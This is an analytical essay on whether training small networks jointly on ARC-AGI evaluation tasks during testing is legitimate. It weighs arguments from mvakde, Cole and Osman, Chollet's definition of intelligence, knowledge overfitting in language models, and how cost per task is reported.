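The first six leaves belong to species A and the last four to species B. If the leaves arrive one at a time, the sensible method is to compare each with the two labelled leaves and choose the closer one. That puts the dividing line at 25 mm, so the leaves of 26 and 27 mm are wrongly assigned to species B and the score is eight out of ten.

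Someone who sees all ten lengths at once can do better. Together with those of the labelled leaves, the lengths form two clusters, one from 20 to 27 mm and the other from 30 to 34 mm. Moving the dividing line into the gap between them classifies all ten correctly without any new labels. If this person later has to identify leaves one at a time in a forest, without first seeing them as a batch, they will do worse than their score suggests.

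The gain depends on the two clusters matching the two species. If the leaves of 26 and 27 mm had belonged to species B, the simple method would have scored ten and the clustering method eight. Information about the inputs helps only when their pattern is related to the answers.

mvakde's defence that every solver gets the test inputs anyway doesn't fully meet this argument, and neither does his point that ignoring them makes little sense for researchers who want systems to keep learning after deployment. A solver working on one task needs only that task's test input. The extra information in the leaf example comes from the other nine leaves, which in ARC would be the test inputs of other tasks.

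His experiments are a better defence. In the second version, training on inputs as well as outputs scored about 40%, compared with 44% for outputs alone, so if the inputs leaked useful information, the network gained nothing measurable from it. The objection doesn't apply to HRM or TRM, because neither trains on the unsolved test inputs. The readers' note was right that the first version used the inputs, but it went too far in calling this a universally recognised flaw, because statisticians have studied learning from unlabelled test cases for decades, as Vapnik's work on transduction shows.

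The other tasks' demonstration pairs could reveal much more than their test inputs, because they include outputs. The commenter on *i am worried about near term non llm ai developments* who had read HRM's code pointed out that the evaluation tasks are harder than the training tasks, so a system that learned only from the training tasks would have to generalise from easy tasks to hard ones. HRM also trains on the hard tasks' demonstration pairs, so its score doesn't show that it can do this.

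Every solver must use the target task's own demonstration pairs, but for each task HRM also gets worked examples from 399 other tasks of the harder kind. These examples don't reveal the target's rule, but they show what harder rules look like, and a system given only one task would not have them. This is the strongest of the arguments about leaked information.

### All the tasks at once

Outside a contest, people usually meet problems one at a time rather than in batches of a hundred. This is one of the few objections in mvakde's list of criticisms that he accepts, calling it "valid, but again nuanced".

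Vakde is not sure that humans learn from only one test question at a time. A reader on Hacker News described always going through nearly the whole exam before starting, partly to find the most approachable problems and partly because some questions helped with others. Vakde replied that he did the same, and that solving an easier problem often taught him something he needed for a harder one.

The objection fails as an accusation of cheating, because the organisers hand over all the tasks together and an entry can use them without breaking a rule or exploiting a loophole. People also carry ideas from one question to another when they get the chance.

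A jointly trained network's score can depend a lot on which other tasks are in the batch. If the falling-cells task is batched with the task about cells dropping onto a shelf, the network might pick up the right interpretation. If it is batched with symmetry puzzles instead, the network gets no such hint and might wrongly slide the picture down in one piece, even though the task and the network's design are the same.

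A critic on Hacker News made a similar complaint about a system whose performance "relies on the arbitrary size and shape of this particular dataset". Another commenter suspected that adding unrelated or garbage questions to the evaluation set would lower the score. This would be easy to test. The added questions might change a jointly trained system's answers to the original tasks, but they shouldn't affect a system that treats each task separately, apart from random variation between runs.

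Some real work does come in batches. A hospital might have an archive of scans to label, or a library thousands of old pages to transcribe, and a system that learns from the whole collection is doing that job properly. But Chollet designed ARC to test how well a solver handles a task it could not have prepared for. A solver that can solve a task only when it receives hundreds of others at the same time has a narrower ability than one that can solve a task on its own.

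### An identifier that needs training

N8 Programs, an X user, had a different complaint, about HRM's task identifiers. In a review that Kellogg shared in another *Bluesky Thread*, they admired most of the HRM paper but saw "one red flag" in its ARC method. In ARC, a solver must work out a rule from a few examples. HRM learns the rules during training, then uses an identifier to select the right one at test time. N8 Programs described this as "memorizing a bag of functions and recalling one with a pre-determined ID", and thought it went against the idea of generalising from a few examples.

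HRM therefore can't attempt a new task without more training. N8 Programs proposed creating a new identifier for each new task and training it on that task's demonstration pairs and some augmented copies. The reviewer expected this to work about as well, because HRM already learned many of its identifiers from three or four examples. The reviewer also considered it "fully in the spirit of ARC".

Later work supports the general idea, but McGovern found that its simplest form, training only new identifiers, wasn't enough for TRM. *How to Train Your HRM* treats test-time training as necessary because each task involves an entirely new transformation. It divides training into three stages: pre-training on the available data, fine-tuning on the evaluation tasks at test time, and training a specialised model for each task.

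Whether the objection succeeds depends on what counts as the solver. A trained HRM network can't solve an unfamiliar ARC task on its own, and it is wrong to call it a general puzzle-solver. But the contest scores the whole procedure, including any training during the test, and that procedure starts with a few demonstration pairs and ends with a rule that works on a new grid. On Hacker News, Vakde argued the same about his own system, saying that the training algorithm matters, not the weights, though he admitted he had no hard evidence for this.

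The identifiers have a practical drawback, since each new task requires more training, whereas a language model could just read the examples. But they don't make the method dishonest. The complaint applies equally to VARC, so it isn't really about sharing tasks.

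## The view that this is legitimate learning

Defenders of joint test-time training deny that it is cheating, and they also hold that a system which learns from the evaluation tasks is doing what ARC-AGI requires. mvakde has made this case at the greatest length, and he and others support it with several arguments. Most of these are good arguments for learning something during the test, but fewer justify learning from the demonstration pairs of other evaluation tasks, which is the practice in dispute.

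### What counts as a test label

mvakde defines "training on test" as training on the test outputs. On most benchmarks, it is obvious what those are. In an image recognition test, for example, the only labels are the names of the things in the photographs, and those names are the answers. An ARC evaluation task contains several output grids. Every solver receives some of them and at least one stays hidden, so it is less obvious which are test labels.

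*Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes an ARC task as a set of demonstration pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and one or more test inputs. For a task with a single test input, x* denotes that input and y* its hidden output.

A benchmark like this tests learning-to-learn, or meta-learning: it measures how well a system picks up a new rule, whereas an ordinary benchmark measures how well it has learned one particular rule. One case in such a benchmark is a whole task:

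```
case    X = { (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), x* }
label   Y = y*
```

The training tasks come with both X and Y. During the test, the evaluation tasks come with X only.

Learning therefore happens at two levels. At the inner level, a solver works out the rule of one task, using the demonstration outputs y₁, …, yₙ as labels. At the outer level, the benchmark scores the solver across many tasks, and those outputs are part of the question. In the falling-cells task, the output of pair A, with the 3 on the floor, is a label for finding the rule, but the only label for scoring is the grid with the 4 and the 6 side by side on the bottom row.

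By this definition, a system trains on the test if the test output (Y) of any evaluation task influences its weights. HRM, TRM and both versions of the small transformer do not do this, and ARC Prize cleared HRM of data leakage on the same grounds. The definition has to be roughly right, because if demonstration outputs counted as test labels, every human who has solved an ARC task would have cheated by looking at the demonstrations.

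But the definition only settles whether answers leaked. It doesn't settle whether the answer to one task depends on which other tasks are in the batch. Let T stand for the solved training tasks and A for a system's whole procedure, including any training. For the i-th of k evaluation tasks, the two ways of working are:

```
each task alone    answer i = A(T, Xᵢ)
joint training     answer i = A(T, X₁, X₂, …, Xₖ)
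```

Training on each evaluation task separately and training on all of them jointly are both legitimate on this view, because neither uses the tasks' test outputs. Joint training differs in that replacing one task in the batch can change the answers to the others. ARC Prize noted that HRM's training lets some learning transfer between evaluation tasks in this way.

Chollet and colleagues describe ARC-AGI as a set of independent tasks. This can mean that each task contains everything a solver needs to find its rule, which is how the designers built them. Tasks that are independent in this sense can still resemble each other, so the description doesn't rule out using one to help solve another. It would be false to call the tasks independent in the sense that one carries no information about another, since concepts such as gravity and symmetry recur throughout the benchmark.

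### Learning from the examples provided

The next argument is that ARC is meant to require learning during the test. Nobody can prepare for a task's rule, so a solver has to learn it from the examples provided. *ARC-AGI 2025*, a review of research on the benchmark, describes how often people are surprised by the gap between the training tasks and the hidden ones. A system that overfits the training tasks could score 0% on the hidden set, and the review concludes that some form of adaptation during the test is crucial.

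Cole and Osman compare ARC with Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark in which a system must learn to recognise new kinds of object from a few photographs. Systems did well on Mini-ImageNet without much learning during the test, because all its tasks involve classifying images and a network with good general features for recognising objects can reuse them. In ARC, reusing features can hurt performance, because a feature that mattered in earlier tasks may lead the solver to overlook the detail that matters in the current one. Cole and Osman conclude that an ARC solver should start the test with a method of learning rather than ready-made features.

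This is a convincing argument for learning from the target task, but it doesn't yet give any reason to learn from the others. Taken literally, it counts against doing so, because if every task had an entirely new rule, the other 399 tasks could teach a solver nothing about the one it is working on. *How to Train Your HRM* goes from saying that each task is an entirely new transformation to saying that training "on the evaluation tasks" is needed, without explaining why the other tasks would help. Each task may well need training on its own demonstration pairs, but it doesn't follow that all the tasks should share one network.

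To close the gap, defenders need to show that the tasks overlap and that a solver can use the overlap. mvakde tries to do this in *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)*, a post he wrote shortly before building his transformer. Like CompressARC's developers, he starts from the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that describes the data most briefly. A full-size grid takes about 3,000 bits to write out cell by cell, so there is a lot to save. He then adds that when two sets of data have patterns in common, describing them together takes less space than describing them separately. In the usual notation:

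K(A, B) ≈ K(A) + K(B) − I(A : B)

Here K is the length of the shortest description, and I, the mutual information, is the amount of information A and B share. According to mvakde, ARC tasks share a great deal because their designers built all of them from the same basic concepts. The shortest description would therefore cover every task at once, including the hidden ones. He criticises even CompressARC for compressing each task separately, and concludes that every system must train on the hidden tasks during testing.

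Some invented numbers show how a shorter description could lead to a better answer. Suppose the rule "each cell falls on its own" takes 200 bits to state, and "the picture slides down in one piece" takes 190. Both rules fit pairs A and B, so the shortest description of the falling-cells task alone uses the sliding rule and gives the wrong answer. Now add the task in which loose cells drop separately onto a shelf. Only separate falling fits its demonstration pairs, so any description of the two tasks together must include the 200-bit rule. The description can then refer back to that rule for the falling-cells task in perhaps 10 bits, for a total of 210. Stating a different rule for each task would take 390. The shortest joint description therefore uses separate falling for both tasks, which correctly puts the 4 and the 6 side by side.

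mvakde's post suggests another way in which tasks could help each other. In some tasks the test input differs systematically from the demonstration inputs: it might have the same pattern turned by 90 degrees. A network that has only practised on the upright pattern may fail on the turned one. If the grids of some other task show the same kind of change, a network trained on both has a better chance.

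Of all the arguments on the defenders' side, this one gives the most direct reason to use the other evaluation tasks. How strong a reason depends on what a solver already has from the training tasks. If one of them already contains separate falling, the description of the falling-cells task can refer back to that for the same 10 bits, and the shelf task adds nothing. What matters is the information that the evaluation tasks share with each other over and above what they share with the training tasks:

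I(Xᵢ : other evaluation tasks | T)

This quantity may well be small, since mvakde believes the training tasks already cover the concepts in the evaluation tasks. According to Chollet and colleagues, the public training tasks were designed to expose solvers to all the "Core Knowledge" they need, a psychology term for notions such as simple arithmetic that children typically acquire before age four. The remaining benefit is practice at combining these notions, which is more modest than what the post promises.

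The formula also concerns the shortest possible description, which nobody knows how to find and which training a real network only approximates. A shared network can describe the batch well overall and still get a particular task wrong. Akyürek and colleagues' language model did worse when all its tasks shared one adapter. The post predicted that every solver would improve once it began to compress data it had been ignoring, but mvakde's own second transformer gained nothing from learning to predict input grids. When he announced the first version, mvakde wrote that he couldn't say why it worked and that compression was his best guess.

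### Carrying the training data into the test

mvakde, posting as evilmathkid, supported his comparison of ARC with an open-textbook exam by citing three accepted methods that keep training data for use at test time. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every labelled example and gives each new case the label of the stored example most like it. A support vector machine keeps the training examples closest to the boundary between its two classes, because they determine where the boundary runs. A replay buffer stores past experience that a system trains on repeatedly, often so that new learning doesn't erase the old.

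The comparison holds for the solved training tasks. A network trained on them before the test stores what it learned in its weights, while the small transformer is given the tasks themselves and trains on them during the test. Both use the same information, and only the timing of the computation differs. If anything, the transformer is at a disadvantage, because it has to fit its training into the 12 hours.

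TZubiri replied that people may do whatever they like with their training set, and that the worry was about the test set. That correctly answers this particular argument. In the leaf example, comparing each leaf with the two labelled ones was a nearest-neighbour method and needed no other unlabelled leaves. Moving the dividing line did need them, and the use of nearest neighbours doesn't settle whether that is legitimate.

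A defender might respond that the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks are labelled examples too, and that ARC's own data files mark them "train". But this returns to the inner level, where the answer to the charge of training on the test was that these pairs belong to the case X, as part of the question. Someone who relies on that answer can't also count the same pairs as outside training data. mvakde himself describes his model as receiving a training set and, separately, the questions. His comparison with accepted methods holds only for the training tasks.

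### Learning after deployment

ARC has no rule that a solver must stop learning when the test begins, and people keep learning while they take it. Companies usually freeze a language model's weights before they release it, and many people have come to think it natural for a model to finish learning before it is tested. mvakde calls the related habit of ignoring test inputs a "dogma".

Cole and Osman, who competed as part of the MindsAI team, describe deep learning as consisting of an untrained network and an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Together these produce a trained network, which is normally the only part used during the test. But an ARC task calls for an abstraction that the trained network may not have, and producing new abstractions requires both the network and the optimiser. Cole and Osman therefore treat the pair as the solver and run both during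 the test.

Cole and Osman illustrate why reading the examples once might not be enough. In one task, several coloured lines cross each other, and the answer is the colour of the line that crosses none. A solver might guess that the answer is the colour of the thinnest line, because the first few examples happen to fit. By then it has read all the grids with thickness in mind and ignored the crossings, so it needs to read them again with a different idea of what matters. Fine-tuning allows this, and Cole and Osman fine-tune on much the same leave-one-out exercises as Akyürek and colleagues.

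Cole and Osman trained the language model LongT5 further on ARC-like tasks, then tested it on the private set of ARC-AGI-1 with two hours on one graphics processor. The model alone scored 5%. Voting over rotated and reflected versions of each task raised this to 13%, and fine-tuning during the test raised it to 39%. A later version, with more training on ARC-like tasks, reached 58% by their count, slightly more than the team's recorded score in the 2024 contest.

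Training before the test also mattered. A larger model that had seen only about a tenth of the ARC-like training data scored higher than the smaller one before fine-tuning, at 18% with voting, but reached only 26% after it. Cole and Osman think the longer training taught the smaller model useful habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a guess against every pair. So their optimiser started from much more useful weights than HRM's, which starts from random ones.

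Treating the optimiser as part of the solver supports Vakde's claim that the training algorithm matters and the weights don't. It also fits the reason for keeping tasks secret. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains that the creators of a solution must not know the problems, since they might otherwise build their own intelligence into it. If a network is first exposed to the hidden tasks during the test and learns from them then, its performance doesn't depend on its creators' knowledge of those tasks.

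However, Cole and Osman adapt their model to the task at hand. They defend changing the weights during the test, but their argument doesn't show whether to train on the demonstration pairs from one task or from four hundred.

The broader appeal to continual learning does apply to other tasks, because a deployed system that keeps learning will carry lessons from one job to the next. Suppose a system solves the shelf task in the morning and uses what it learned on the falling-cells task in the afternoon. People would call this experience, so it would be strange to call it cheating. A program library that grows during the test works the same way.

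Joint training differs from this in the order of events. A deployed system has to answer its first case before its tenth arrives, so its answer to case i can draw only on X₁ to Xᵢ. HRM trains on all 400 evaluation tasks before it answers any of them, so even its first answer can benefit from the last task. HRM also starts afresh with each batch, so it does not accumulate experience as the phrase "continual learning" suggests. McGovern's version of TRM is closer to continual learning because it builds on what the network learned from the public tasks, but it too trains on all the hidden tasks before answering.

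### Which arguments extend to the other tasks

| Argument | Does it cover solved training tasks? | Does it cover the target's demonstration pairs? | Does it cover other evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only test outputs are test labels | Yes | Yes | Yes, as something permitted |
| ARC tests learning from examples | No | Yes | No |
| Tasks with shared patterns are best compressed together | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less so if the training tasks already contain the concepts |
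| Accepted methods carry their training data | Yes | No | No |
| The network and its optimiser are the solver | No | Yes | No |
| Learning should continue after deployment | Yes | Yes | Only for tasks that arrived earlier |

The defence of joint training therefore depends mainly on the definition of a test label and the argument from compression. The definition shows that joint training uses no forbidden answers, but a permitted practice may still be useless. The compression argument gives a reason to expect some benefit, though that alone wouldn't make the practice fair, since using forbidden answers would help too. Given that the contest provides all its tasks at once, the two arguments together are enough to answer the accusation of cheating, but they don't show that a jointly trained system could have solved each task in isolation from the others.

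## The view that it is allowed but the score means something else

Some people accept that joint test-time training breaks no rule but object to how others read its scores. One complaint is that a score of 44% from a small network trained on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs is no evidence of general reasoning. The other is that such a score shouldn't appear on the same chart as a language model's.

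### Judging the network or the way it was trained

The critic on Hacker News who said that the small transformer relies on the size and shape of one dataset linked this to the frame problem. That is the old difficulty in AI of getting a system to tell which facts matter to a problem without checking everything it knows. People wrote ARC's tasks by hand, and only about a thousand of them, so nearly every task is useful practice for the others. A network trained on them never has to find the relevant examples, because the designers have already gathered them. Outside ARC, the critic argued, superficial differences would stop the network from seeing which examples bear on which problem. They suggested imagining that the network secretly replaced Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, and was asked to write code or answer everyday questions.

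One objection is that the network would obviously fail. Vakde replied that the training algorithm matters, not the weights. In his view, language model developers choose a very broad training set and stop training before release. For a narrower job, a developer could choose a smaller set that covers it and let the network keep training while it works. He saw no reason why this couldn't extend to more complex jobs, but he wasn't claiming to have built a general intelligence.

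It matters a great deal whether people judge the model with fixed weights or the whole procedure, including test-time training. In *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, N8python reports results for another small transformer, with 50 million parameters. It solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks with fixed weights and a single answer per test input, and 47.75% with test-time training, 128 augmented candidate answers and two attempts. The extra candidates and the second attempt account for some of the increase, but the score with fixed weights is clearly a poor guide to what the whole procedure can do.

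However, Vakde's reply answers only part of the objection. His method starts with a person choosing a training set that covers the task, and the critic's point was that this choice is the hard part. Joint training also provides a second well-chosen collection, the evaluation tasks themselves, with no extra work.

The procedure also includes design work specific to ARC, such as the three coordinates that the small transformer gives every cell. When Vakde replaced these with ordinary one-dimensional positions, the score fell from 44% to 24%. A task that doesn't involve pairs of grids would need a different representation, which somebody would have to design. The best evidence for Vakde's claim would be good results from the same procedure in a very different domain, but so far he has reported results only on ARC.

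### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet, who created ARC, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data. He gave the example of a program that stores every situation it has met along with a suitable action, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough data, it could master any video game but would be no better prepared for the next one.

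Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. For a single task, his formula comes to roughly this:

```
skill × generalisation difficulty
---------------------------------
       priors + experience
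```

The full version averages this over the whole range of tasks and gives more weight to tasks that people value more. Apart from skill, Chollet measures each quantity by the length of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, H(S) its length, and H(S | K) the length of the shortest program that produces S when the information K is already available. Then:

```
priors       =  [ H(S) − H(S | system at the start) ] / H(S)

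experience   =  sum over training steps of
                [ H(S | system now) − H(S | system now, new data) ] / H(S)

difficulty   =  H(S | simplest rule that fits the examples,
                      system at the start) / H(S)
```

Priors are the share of the solution that the system has before it sees the task. Experience is the share that the data supply during training. Both include only relevant information, so knowing French adds almost nothing to either when the task is about falling cells. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing when the system has its starting knowledge and the simplest rule that fits the examples. In the falling-cells task, that rule might be that the picture slides down in one piece, and the difficulty is how much a solver must change it so that each cell falls separately.

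This definition supports Vakde's view of what to judge. Chollet distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. In his example, the intelligent system is an algorithm that builds and trains neural networks for games, and the skill program is the trained network for one game. He compares this to an engineer writing a program to solve an IQ test question, where the intelligence is the engineer's rather than the program's.

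The definition also supports the critic, because it counts knowledge that developers build into a training algorithm as part of the algorithm's priors. The three coordinates would add to the small transformer's priors and lower its rating. Chollet also holds that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, so a test on ARC alone measures a procedure's efficiency only for ARC tasks.

Chollet hoped that success on ARC would indicate ability on a wider range of tasks, because ARC assumes only the basic knowledge that all humans share, and because people's results on similar tests predict how well they do at other mental work. But he called this highly speculative, and listed as one of ARC's weaknesses that nobody had checked whether scores predict performance outside the test. He also explained that the evidence from humans might not carry over to machines, because a person needs general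 intelligence to learn to play chess well but a chess program doesn't. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism, that an approach built so tightly around one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class.

The complaint about generality is correct, but it applies to every ARC score. Joint training adds to the problem only if the other tasks' examples give the solver information it should not have had.

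### Do other tasks' examples count as experience?

Chollet's formulas don't directly cover this case, because he assumed for simplicity that a system carries nothing over from one task to the next. CompressARC works this way, but HRM doesn't. Chollet said his definitions could be extended to systems that keep learning across overlapping tasks. He also sketched a possible ARC solver that would reuse pieces of programs that had been useful in other ARC tasks, so he evidently didn't think that carrying something between tasks was improper. He didn't specify whether those other tasks could be evaluation tasks.

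If Chollet's definitions are extended, information from other tasks has to count. He describes priors plus experience as the system's total exposure to information about the problem, and a demonstration pair from another evaluation task is part of that exposure whenever it helps the system solve the problem.

Some invented numbers show what difference this makes. Suppose that the program for the falling-cells task is 200 bits long. A solver's built-in knowledge of cells, floors and movement supplies 100 bits, and pairs A and B supply another 60. The remaining 40 bits settle whether the cells fall separately or together. A solver that works alone has to get past this gap by itself, perhaps through a good general preference for one kind of rule. A jointly trained solver gets the 40 bits from the task in which loose cells drop onto a shelf. Suppose that both solvers give the right answer, so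 that each has a skill of 1:

| | Solver working alone | Jointly trained solver |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 100/200 = 0.5 | 100/200 = 0.5 |
| Experience from pairs A and B | 60/200 = 0.3 | 60/200 = 0.3 |
| Experience from the shelf task | 0 | 40/200 = 0.2 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 40/200 = 0.2 | 40/200 = 0.2 |
| Rating | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.20 |

On a benchmark, both solvers would get full credit for this task. By Chollet's measure, the jointly trained one did slightly worse because it needed more information to reach the same answer.

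The joint solver can still have a higher average rating. Suppose there are ten tasks like this one, and a failed task scores zero. If the solver working alone gets four right, its average is 4 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.10. If the joint solver gets six right, its average is 6 × 0.20 / 10 = 0.12. With five right, it would only tie. Counting the extra examples therefore reduces the credit for joint training, but joint training still rates higher if it solves enough additional tasks.

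The table counts the shelf task as experience, which makes sense when the network starts from random weights after all the tasks have arrived. If the network had trained on the shelf task beforehand, the 40 bits would be among its priors. Its starting knowledge and the two pairs would then contain the whole solution, so the generalisation difficulty and the rating would both be zero. The rating therefore depends heavily on whether a system learns from the other tasks during the test or before it.

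The number of extra tasks matters much less than it might seem, because the formula counts only what is both relevant and new to the system. HRM trains on 399 other evaluation tasks, but anything it already learned from the training tasks doesn't count again. However, the compression argument in *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)* works only if the other tasks supply a lot of new information. If they do, they also provide a lot of experience, and the scores reflect correspondingly less efficient learning.

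Chollet's formula also penalises slow learners. It counts a repeated example as more experience only if the learner can still gain something from it, so repeats count for a system that learns gradually but not for one that takes in an example at once. This would lower the rating of any network that learns through thousands of small corrections, including CompressARC, which sees only one task.

Nobody can calculate these ratings for a real system, since there is no general way to find the shortest program. Chollet accepted that fully measuring prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommended comparing only systems that have similar priors and can learn the same range of tasks, to see which needs the least experience to reach a fixed level of skill. HRM, TRM and the small transformer come reasonably close to meeting these conditions when compared with each other, but nowhere near when compared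 with a language model.

### ARC material that language models learn before the test

On the Hacker News thread, one reader thought that updating weights during the evaluation was possibly "not really cheating" but still made comparisons unfair, because the other models on the chart probably don't do it. Vakde answered that most contest entries do, including those built on language models. He said commercial language models don't because nobody has made it work cleanly at their scale. He also argued that language models have a bigger advantage, because their developers train them on large amounts of ARC-like material before the test.

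The best-documented case is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a preview version scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained this version on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of the 400 tasks. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without this training, so it couldn't tell how much the tasks had helped. ARC Prize later described the training material as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which readers could mistakenly take to include evaluation tasks.

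OpenAI had used only solved training tasks, which everyone agrees are available for training. One forum user still wrote that o3 had cheated, but realised the mistake within hours. The user removed the accusation, leaving the word only in quotation marks, and apologised, explaining that a public training set exists to be trained on.

The author still claimed that o3's score meant something different from other models' scores. They thought people were running two tests under one name. In one, a developer fits a model to the public tasks and tests it on hidden ones. In the other, a general model attempts the puzzles without preparation. The author pointed out that specialised contest entries had outscored o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, yet nobody thought they were more intelligent than o1. Readers could see that those entries were specialists, but o3 looked like a general model taking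 the unprepared test.

One reader replied that nearly every advance in machine learning comes with different data or a changed method, so by this reasoning all of them would need a caveat. Another asked why people objected to a little ARC training before the test when nobody had objected to an earlier top-scoring system that trained only on ARC during the test. These replies are good reasons not to single out o3, but they don't show that the scores measure the same thing. People at OpenAI said that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had done no work aimed specifically at the benchmark. That doesn't settle how much the tasks helped, because a few hundred examples can teach a model a format and a style of problem even when they are a very small part of its training data.

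OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained the public version of o3 directly on ARC, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure likely because the tasks are online. The Decoder reported that this version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium, compared with 76% and 88% for the two preview runs. It was also smaller, handled images as well as text and used less computation than the preview, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the lack of direct training on ARC.

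The forum author had assumed that other language models had no such preparation, but later evidence makes this doubtful. In late 2025, ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, by sending it grids as plain lists of digits, with instructions that didn't mention ARC or colours. Chollet and colleagues report that the model's reasoning still included the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", which match the colours ARC's displays use for 3 and 6. The model couldn't have worked out these colours from the digits, so it must have learned the convention in training.

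ARC Prize (2025), in its review of that year's contest, took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. The colour code shows that Gemini had learned about the benchmark, but a model could learn the code from articles and software about ARC without practising on thousands of tasks. The code certainly doesn't show that Gemini had learned any hidden answers.

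Chollet and colleagues call the wider problem "knowledge overfitting". Keeping the scoring tasks secret stops a model from memorising them. But if the secret tasks closely resemble the public ones, a reasoning model that has learned a lot from the public ones can still score higher than its general ability would allow. Chollet and colleagues believe this is happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they can't tell whether it is deliberate or measure how much it helps.

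Their explanation and the case for joint training both depend on the fact that ARC tasks resemble each other. A language model can exploit this resemblance before the test, using solved tasks and any imitations its developers have produced, while the small transformer exploits it during the test, using tasks whose final answers are hidden.

mvakde goes further and attributes most of the language models' progress to training on synthetic ARC tasks. His evidence is that models which did well on ARC-AGI-1 did badly when ARC-AGI-2 appeared, and that language models without the extra training for reasoning still score in single digits on it. That is consistent with his explanation, but ARC-AGI-2 was also designed to be harder, so scores would have fallen anyway. He says himself that the role of synthetic data is only probable.

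Vakde is therefore right that language models aren't a clean standard for judging his network. But their advantage doesn't cancel out his network's use of the evaluation tasks, because nobody knows how large either effect is on a chart that mixes the two. If a language model scores 10 points more than the small transformer, the gap could come from better reasoning, more ARC-like practice or both, and the network's access to the whole batch may have narrowed it. Chollet took a stricter view in 2019, writing that nobody should use a test like ARC on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes, which would exclude every modern language model if applied literally.

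### What cost per task hides

Charts of ARC results usually show cost as well as accuracy, so that nobody can get a high position just by buying more computation. ARC Prize has called accuracy scores without costs "marketing, not science". *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Cost is usually measured per task, which works well when a system spends money on each task separately but is misleading when one training run serves all of them.

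Let F be the cost of the shared training run, c the cost of producing one answer, and n the number of tasks:

```
reported cost per task          =  F/n + c
cost of solving one task alone  =  F + c
```

The second version of the small transformer cost 67 cents for 400 tasks, or about 0.17 cents per task. Suppose 60 cents went on training and 7 cents on producing answers. Someone with one new task couldn't buy a solution for 0.17 cents, because the network would have to train on it first. Even if leaving out the other 399 tasks halved the training cost, the price would be about 30 cents, or roughly 180 times the reported figure.

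For language models, the charts leave out a different cost, that of training the model, which takes far more computation than answering the tasks. ARC Prize's figures cover only the answering, and even those may be estimates. ARC Prize now lists the o3 preview at $26 per task for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one. It calculated these figures from a price per token and the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI had never sold the preview version, so ARC Prize used another model's price. It has since switched to a different model's price, which changed the listed cost although the computation was the same.

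There is a reasonable case for leaving out the cost of a language model's original training, because the model does many other jobs for millions of people and only a tiny share of that cost belongs to a few hundred ARC tasks. The small transformer is used only for ARC, so its whole training cost belongs there. But this reasoning covers only a language model's general training. If its developers also paid for practice on ARC-like tasks, that money was spent on ARC, and the charts leave it out.

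When mvakde announced his first version, he compared his $2 cost, which covered training and answering, with other systems' costs, which mostly covered only answering. This made his system look more expensive than it would have on equal terms. But the same chart also placed his public-set score among private-set scores, which he admitted was "shady". Critics then objected that cost per task spreads his training cost over the whole batch. mvakde replied that the organisers report every model this way, including TRM, but he agreed that the comparison was "apples to oranges". For the second version, he switched to what he calls lifetime compute, the cost of training from scratch plus answering every task. He also removed the language models from the chart and kept only CompressARC, HRM and TRM.

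This is a clear improvement, because it counts the shared training run and compares systems that all start from random weights. But the total still depends on the number of tasks. CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per task on an RTX 4070 graphics card, according to Chollet and colleagues, so 400 tasks would take around 133 hours. The small transformer does all 400 in an hour and a half on a faster card, an RTX 5090, so it looks far more efficient. With a single task, CompressARC is faster. It still needs 20 minutes, while the transformer needs about 45 even if its training time is halved.

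Lifetime compute also leaves out the experiments a developer runs before settling on a design. More importantly, Chollet wanted to control for information, which money and computing time don't measure. He mentioned compute only as something others might want to add to his formula. A cheap system can still draw on a lot of information from other tasks. Still, one of the hopes people had for ARC was that each new task would take little compute. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* argues that the successful methods of 2024 didn't meet this hope, because they needed large numbers of augmented examples and candidate answers, and calls this "the bitter lesson of ARC". The small transformer is much cheaper, but it still trains on augmented examples, which mvakde says he hates and wants to remove.

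## What the measurements show

The dispute depends partly on how many points a system gains from having the other evaluation tasks and whether its score holds up on tasks its developers have never seen. Researchers can measure both.

The first quantity is the cross-task gain, which is a system's score when it has all the evaluation tasks together minus its score when it answers each one alone, with everything else equal. Keeping everything else equal is difficult, and other factors also varied in the two best-known experiments.

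### Taking tasks away from HRM and the small transformer

ARC Prize retrained HRM on only the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks, leaving out the training tasks and ConceptARC, which are usually part of its training data. HRM's score on the public evaluation set fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that learning carried over from other tasks has limited benefits.

The experiment removed only material that nobody objects to. Each evaluation task could still help HRM solve the other 399, which is the kind of help in dispute, as ARC Prize acknowledged. ARC Prize did not measure this help by running HRM on one task at a time, but guessed that HRM would then score about 21%, close to CompressARC's score.

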